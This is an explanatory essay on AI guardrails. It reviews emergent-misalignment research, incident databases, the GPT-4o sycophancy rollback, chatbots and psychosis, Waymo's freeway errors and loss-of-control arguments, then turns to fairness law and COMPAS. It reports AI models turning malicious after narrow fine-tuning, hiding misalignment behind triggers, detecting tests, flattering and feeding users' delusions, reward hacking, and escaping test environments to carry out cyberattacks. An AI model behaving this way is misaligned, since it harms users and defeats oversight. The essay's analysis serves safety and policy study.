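Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, made the insecure-code discovery by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset had 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in it labelled the code as insecure.

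The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with programming. The model said AI should enslave humans and suggested poisoning an annoying husband. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

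*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control experiments that helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, so training on code wasn't enough to produce it. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes didn't show it either, which suggested that the flaws themselves mattered less than what they implied about whoever was writing the code. The team also compared the insecure-code model with models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, while the insecure-code model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training.

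The teaching control now looks less decisive. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller model, which gave malicious answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. These rates are low and come from one model, but the original explanation predicts the opposite pattern.

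The broader effect has held up better. Wang's team wrote good and bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, but good advice on the same subject didn't. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The team also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. The effect therefore doesn't depend on copying examples that a malicious-sounding model wrote.

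Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so strengthening that character helps the model fit the new data, but also brings out the character's other behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with such a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern in an ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model made that model less so. When Nadaf blocked a similar set of patterns throughout fine-tuning, malicious answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns changed nothing. However, blocking the similar set also stopped the model from learning the task it was being trained on.

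How often the effect occurs depends heavily on the model and the questions. Researchers at Imperial College London reported rates of 40% after training on bad medical or financial advice and similar data, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Betley's. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to put such results on a common scale. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Scores could run from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same prompts produced scores near zero.

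The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the fine-tuning method changed less of Qwen3.8-27B than of the others and the researchers trained each combination only once. They also found that, on average across the models, fine-tuning on insecure code no longer produced malicious answers to eight of Betley's original questions, even though discrimination had increased. Anyone testing with only those questions would have missed that increase.

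Two studies also raise doubts about how easily this could happen by accident. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and domination. These didn't reliably produce the effect, but artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code had to be bad before their standard test detected the effect. A developer would need to be quite careless, or the victim of sabotage, to reach those levels.

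The effect also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which its misalignment score was 0.1%. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that similar repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On ordinary questions it gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a code template. They also tested a model trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes. It gave harmless suggestions for boredom on a road trip, but malicious ones 8.7% of the time for boredom on a fishing trip.

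The same team trained a model on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It still misbehaved when a question contained hints of code. Wang's repaired model may have had the same hidden problem, since most of the questions used to test it were ordinary.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A developer in 2026 could therefore forecast some of what surprised Betley's team, but researchers could look for a predictor only after emergent misalignment had been discovered.

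### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

A model's abilities can be as surprising as its bad behaviour. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities really appear this way, testing today's model is a poor way to predict what next year's will be able to do.

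Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p¹⁰.

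| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single digits rises steadily down the table, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 90% of the claimed jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods.

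This is a strong argument about measurement, but users often need the whole answer to be right, just as a bank transfer goes to the wrong account if nine digits are correct and the tenth is not. In a 2024 paper, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks on which, even with smoother scoring, performance stayed at chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a threshold. In 2026, Bengio's team still reported that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

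The dispute matters less for guardrails than it first appears, because people can use a smooth measure to anticipate an ability only if someone has thought to measure that ability. Partial credit on arithmetic, for example, would not have shown that a model was becoming good at finding security flaws.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% if p is above about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, but at that rate a billion uses would still produce about 300,000 failures.

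The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after n clean tests is about 3 divided by n. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion clean tests.

Even this calculation overstates what clean results show, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. The model trained on fish recipes could have passed 10,000 questions about road trips. Clean results are even weaker evidence for the models that can detect when they are being tested.

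### Guarding against what nobody predicted

Several AI guardrails can work against harms that nobody predicted, much as a sprinkler system works without anyone knowing which room will catch fire. Coglianese and Crum's case against fixed rules rests partly on the objection that nobody can design a guardrail against something they can't predict. That objection is a good reason to doubt that a list of banned behaviours will ever be complete.

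One safeguard is staged release. Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault that shows up in 3 of every 10,000 uses. If the developer allows 100,000 uses before expanding the release, it should expect about 30 failures, compared with 300,000 in a billion uses. The developer doesn't have to know about the fault in advance, but someone has to be watching for harm and able to stop the release. Incident reporting lets other companies learn from one deployer's failures. The ability to withdraw a system limits the damage once people understand what is going wrong.

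Developers may also be able to monitor a model's internal activity. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona pattern became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the usual test still gave a score of zero. But the researchers already knew which pattern to look for, so this is only limited evidence that monitoring would catch a new kind of problem.

Collingridge gave a similar answer to his dilemma. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct, keep searching for errors and avoid depending on any single option. A hospital following this advice would keep its old procedure in working order after installing an AI system, so it could switch back.

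Civil aviation is a good precedent. It combines backup systems with careful tracking of minor failures, and it has become very safe even though nobody can predict every way a flight might go wrong. However, *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of this success to standardised designs and technically competent operators. Many organisations that deploy AI have no one who could investigate a strange result.

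The reply also depends on somebody noticing the harm. A job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may never find out, and a deceptive answer can look like a good one. People who notice a harm may not report it promptly. The Medicare breach, for example, went unreported for three months. A small first stage will usually miss a fault that occurs once in a million uses, or one that appears only when many systems interact.

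Withdrawing an AI system also has limits. If a company has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, switching off the AI may do more immediate damage than leaving it on. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release. Its safeguards are also easier to remove.

The reply fails when the first serious failure is irreversible. Governments could reduce car pollution after cars were already in use because the environment, on the whole, hadn't collapsed in the meantime. Nobody can undo a pandemic, so guardrails against that kind of harm have to work before release, when the developer has only test results and forecasts.

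## What harm unforeseen behaviour has done, and the harms not yet seen

Most public knowledge of the harm AI systems have done comes from databases of news reports. One of these, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and relies on human editors. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. People often cite figures like these as proof that AI is getting more dangerous.

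### What incident databases count

Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) explains how reports enter the database. Someone submits a source, usually a news article. An editor checks that it describes a specific event with harm or near harm, and asks whether the same thing would probably have happened without the AI system. It counts as near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors add a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing record. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

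The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a larger and more automated monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and picks out events involving AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

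By early December the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The newest entries included a South Korean student who had used a hidden camera and AI to cheat in exams, and an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whose bank stopped him from paying a romance scammer. They also included a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction within years. The monitor classes that warning as a hazard, so public warnings like Tallinn's add to the combined total.

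Even a count limited to real harm is hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = share of incidents reported × amount of use × harm per use

Suppose that in one year people use AI three times as much, journalists report twice the share of incidents, and each use becomes half as likely to cause an incident. The number of reported incidents would triple (3 × 2 × ½), even though each use is safer.

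The OECD team has tried to adjust for this by comparing incidents with all AI-related events in the news. In a January conference talk, OECD (2026) reported that the ratio was stable, and according to the monitor's website, incidents have now fallen as a share of AI news. This ratio is better than a raw count, but the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used. For example, a month with many stock market listings by AI companies would lower the ratio even if AI systems were no safer.

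The databases also miss many incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect them to over-represent wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three databases and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the researchers could match to companies' financial filings. The true total is therefore higher than the count, by an unknown amount.

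Incident counts also don't separate unforeseen behaviour from harm that somebody intended. Deepfake scams are prominent in AI Incident Database (2026), a roundup of that spring's entries, but the software used in them works as the scammer intends.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to measuring how many incidents were surprises. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must warn investors about important risks, so the researchers compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In 45% of the incidents, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Google's parent, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not before changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

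This is only a rough guide to what companies foresaw. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, which any company could have written. A company may also foresee harm to outsiders but not mention it to investors, because it doesn't expect the harm to cost it anything.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version unexpectedly flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

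OpenAI trains its chat models with several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the thumbs-up was a flawed measure of quality.

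The update passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were good. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

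By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to let problems of behaviour and personality block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes offer volunteers an early version, and announce even small updates. It admitted that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus for the company.

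OpenAI did not foresee this failure, but it could have. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The case also shows a weakness in staged release. OpenAI tried the update on a small group first, but it measured whether they liked it, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people like being flattered.

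The episode is weaker as evidence of harm. Hundreds of millions of people could have used the faulty version over about four days, but OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many were harmed. The company could end the exposure quickly because it still had the old model.

### Chatbots and people in distress

The more serious worry is that a chatbot that agrees too readily may worsen a vulnerable person's condition. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how many users might be at risk. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million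 that December. With that many users, the first two percentages would equal about 600,000 and 1.3 million people a week.

Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all 7 but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag 17 people, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a lot. The clinicians who graded the model's answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

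The figures also do not establish cause. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them would have been just as ill without it.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at a large US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. For 17 of the 28, it was a first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had usually amplified existing symptoms. It seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

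Twenty-four of the 28 interactions appear in notes written after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the months studied, and far more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation. They also think their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, which seems generous, since theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and messages. Their figure is probably an undercount, because a case could enter the study only if a clinician had written down something about AI.

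*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The study covered only people with reported harm and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it does not show how common such cases are.

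*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a plausible way that chatbots could draw users into delusion. A chatbot that keeps supplying evidence for what a user already believes could do this even to someone who weighs evidence perfectly. The paper cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and at least 14 linked deaths, some of which have led to lawsuits.

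"Linked" could mean that the chatbot made the person worse, that the person turned to the chatbot for hours a day because they were already becoming ill, or that something else caused both. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors in the episode, which drugs had set off. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest hypotheses but can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

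A better study would follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, starting before any of them become ill. Without such a study, we can say only that chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse, but not how many people this has affected.

It is slightly easier to tell whether the chatbots themselves are improving. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many of US users' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm included a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

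| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those with a poor reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor reply | 60% | 33% |

The estimates suggest that the number of poor replies rose while their rate fell. They rest on strong assumptions, chiefly that OpenAI's figures apply to every other company's chatbot, and the researchers' model gave only a 59% chance that things had improved in this way. By contrast, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, and the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to at least 10,000. Most of that increase came from two entries that summarised many cases at once. One of these was based on OpenAI's published estimate about users with suicidal thoughts, which made the recorded harm look thousands of times larger.

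These figures leave out the people whom chatbots helped. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using an AI chatbot than those on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, but many people are in that position.

### Waymo's freeway failure

A system can do something alarming that nobody expected and still cause less harm than what it replaced. Waymo's robotaxis are the clearest example. In autumn 2026, several of the company's driverless cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

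Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports this alongside Waymo's own safety analysis, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Even if unforeseen behaviour had caused every injury crash involving Waymo's cars, the total would still be far lower than for human drivers.

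Waymo's average across all its driving doesn't show that California was wrong, because it reveals little about what the cars do at a closed freeway, where speeds are higher and people may be working on the road. The cars also run the same software, so several of them made the same mistake. The 82% figure covers injuries, not deaths. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be involved in only about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, too few for a reliable comparison.

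The state's response was narrow, and Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where most of the benefit presumably is.

### Surprises inside the laboratory

In all three cases the AI system was already in public use, but some unexpected behaviour now appears before public release. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed unexpected conduct by models it was using for research, and that same month it told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion. A December entry in the OECD's monitor describes reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic of agents that escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks, including on outside organisations, and says the European Commission was preparing formal investigations. A language model wrote that entry from news coverage, so the details need checking against the companies' own accounts.

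Incidents like these weaken the idea that developers can safely discover dangerous behaviour before release. If an agent can get out of its test environment, the test itself exposes other people to the risk. But people can still find and stop a break-in at one organisation, and repair the damage.

### Loss of control

The extreme form of the argument from unforeseen behaviour is about harm that people couldn't repair. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The argument has roughly five steps:

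1. Developers build systems that outperform people at most important tasks, including hacking and AI research.
2. Training gives some of these systems aims that conflict with what people want.
3. Tests fail to reveal this.
4. The systems are able to prevent people from correcting them or switching them off.
5. The result is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto event in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said this because he worries that models are learning to game the grading in their training, a problem known as reward hacking. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, said there that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

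Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He also judged current models to be low-risk, so his estimate is almost entirely about systems that don't exist yet.

Some evidence supports the earlier steps. Models exploit flawed rewards, narrow training can make them broadly malicious, and they increasingly detect when they are being tested. The evidence for the fourth step is much weaker. Breaking into a statistics portal takes skill, but resisting every attempt to shut a system down would take far more. There are no cases of the fifth step.

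Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of the chance of AI takeover have no record of similar events or well-tested theory behind them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits. For AI takeover, nobody can check whether a person who says 10% is a better forecaster than a person who says 0.1%.

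Breaking the question into steps doesn't remove the difficulty. If each of the five steps has a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 8%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a step is nearer 60% or 80%, yet that difference changes the answer fourfold.

One reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, and it has no past data for that judgement either. Another reply is that researchers can test the early steps, for example by measuring how often models deceive their overseers or escape from test environments. Nobody can fully calibrate an estimate of the risk, but forecasters should take a sharp rise in either measure into account.

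Forecasters' good records on other questions, which some people also cite, are weaker evidence than they seem. Those records come mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one could check a correct forecast of extinction afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 10% shouldn't be treated as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation. If the true figure were 0.1%, the expected harm would be a hundred times smaller, which could reverse the conclusion. But their objection doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. It is a reason to prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, such as securing test environments and reporting escapes quickly, since these also help prevent ordinary break-ins. The moratorium on training advanced models that Tallinn wants would cost far more, and the case for it depends much more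 on the disputed number.

### How far the evidence reaches

Of the five claims that a case for a guardrail needs, these cases mostly bear on the first three.

| | The harm occurs | AI adds to it | Law and markets leave it uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Bad behaviour, yes; injuries uncounted | Yes, compared with the previous version | No, OpenAI reversed it within days |
| Chatbots and distress | Yes, in individual cases | Probably in some; the amount is unknown | Partly; later models reply better |
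| Waymo on freeways | Dangerous driving, but no reported injuries | Fewer injury crashes overall; unknown at closures | No, California stepped in |
| Loss of control | Not so far | It would, by definition | Unknown |

The third column is easy to misread because these corrections depended on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI corrected the GPT-4o update quickly because users noticed the flattery and complained in public. A person whose chatbot is feeding a delusion may think only the chatbot understands them, and so is unlikely to complain. Waymo's cars made their mistake in front of the highway patrol, and California already had a regulator with the power to bar the cars.

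The cases provide much less evidence about whether a guardrail would reduce the harm or be worth its drawbacks. California's freeway ban could provide some evidence on both questions if somebody counts the trips that Waymo's passengers now make with a human driver and how many of those trips end in a crash.

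## What bias means, and why measures of fairness conflict

People often disagree about whether an AI system is biased, partly because they use the word "bias" for at least six different things.

| Sense of "bias" | Example |
|---|---|
| Statistical error | A loan model overestimates every applicant's risk of default by five percentage points |
| Unequal error | It wrongly rejects reliable women more often than reliable men |
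| Unequal outcomes | It approves 60% of men and 50% of women |
| Unequal treatment | It rejects a woman but would have approved a man with an identical application |
| Stereotyped content | A chatbot writing about a surgeon and a nurse nearly always makes the nurse a woman |
| Political slant | A chatbot finds fault with one party's policies more readily than with the other's |

A model can be biased in one sense and not in another. The loan model that overestimates everyone's risk, for example, still treats men and women alike. Correcting one bias can also create another. The lender could equalise its approval rates by accepting women with lower scores, but it would then treat otherwise identical applicants differently because of their sex.

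People also have to decide which groups to compare. Casper and colleagues point out that Western discussions of fairness concentrate on race and gender, while India has a historical caste system, more religious conflict and 22 official languages. A chatbot could therefore pass American tests of bias without being tested for caste bias.

### Intent and effect in law

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law forbids discriminating on. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but harms one group disproportionately, without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better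 jobs. These requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with the work.

Unequal outcomes aren't illegal by themselves. An employer can defend a requirement that produces them by showing that the job needs it. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well and do less harm to the disadvantaged group.

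Disparate impact is especially relevant to AI because a trained model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. If the developer has removed race from the inputs, a rejected applicant will struggle to prove that anyone treated them worse because of race, and may have only evidence of the model's effects.

In 2026 several federal agencies gave up this approach. The Transportation Department dropped its rule in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department decided that a school policy that disproportionately harms one group counts as discrimination only if it is meant to discriminate, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health research organisation KFF describes a similar change at the health department in *HHS’s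 Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate impact cases in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Commission argued that these cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second argument has some merit, since a company that fears a lawsuit over unequal outcomes may quietly adopt a quota. But the company can instead drop a requirement that serves no purpose. If Duke Power had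 stopped requiring diplomas, white applicants without one would have benefited too.

Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and agencies can't repeal a statute. Patients at a hospital that receives federal money are in a weaker position, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under the disparate-impact rules that agencies made for recipients of federal funds. In lending, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued on October 29 over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to eliminate or narrow three protections against discrimination (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

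### Bias as ideology

The same administration has made rules against bias in a different sense. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". It says DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. One example it gives is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them.

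Supporters of the order and supporters of disparate-impact rules both condemn unequal treatment, but they disagree about corrections. Suppose an image generator draws a man for almost every request for a chief executive, and the developer adjusts it to draw women more often. A person worried about stereotypes would say the developer has reduced bias, but under the order the developer may have introduced it. A duty to be accurate doesn't settle this case, because an imaginary chief executive has no correct sex, whereas the historical record shows what George Washington looked like.

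The order covers federal purchases, mainly of language models, so it doesn't restrict a bank's credit score. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. He repeated the order's principle of neutrality but left out its words "such as DEI". Agencies may ask a vendor for the results of its own bias tests, such as its model's answers to pairs of politically oriented prompts. They may also ask whether the vendor changed its model to comply with another government's regulations, which would presumably include a state or European rule against discrimination. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

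The wording has since become less consistent. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that technology companies disliked the phrase "unbiased AI principles", among other terms, in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency. The final clause mostly dropped the phrase (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, but lets the government test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Three weeks later, the Pentagon issued contract templates that still use the original principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

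### How bias gets into a system

Unequal errors and outcomes often begin with the training data. If a group makes up a small part of the records, a model can have a low overall error rate but predict badly for that group. Coglianese and Crum describe an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it disproportionately recommended men. Amazon had trained it on historical data in which an overwhelming majority of applicants were male.

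Adding more women to a hiring model's training data won't reduce its bias much if the labels are unfair. A label is the answer the model learns to predict, such as whether a past applicant got the job. If managers used to reject good female applicants, the model will learn to do the same.

Labels can also be incomplete. A model meant to predict reoffending usually learns from arrests, but many offenders are never caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of former prisoners in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and testing it against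 the same records will appear to confirm this.

Even complete records may measure the wrong thing. An employer who wants good workers might train a model to predict who will stay longest, because length of service is easy to look up. Someone who left because the office had no wheelchair access would then count as a bad hire.

Deleting race or sex from the data often fails because other variables reveal it, as with Coglianese and Crum's example of postal codes. Several variables can reveal it together even if none is very informative alone. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a model has five independent clues about a person, each twice as common in the first group as in the second. Together they make the odds 32 to 1 that the person belongs to the first group, a probability of 97%.

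### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The analysis became the standard example of how two sides can draw opposite conclusions about bias from correct figures. Courts used such scores in several kinds of decision, including sentencing, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed with warnings that year in Loomis. In Broward County, Florida, officials mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

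COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched court records for new offences over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, which we can call a flag. Three measures are important here:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Statisticians also call it positive predictive value.
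- **The false positive rate** is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the system wrongly flags.
- **The false negative rate** is the share of people who do reoffend whom the system fails to flag.

Each measure can serve as a standard of fairness if it has to be equal for both groups. The results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
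| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

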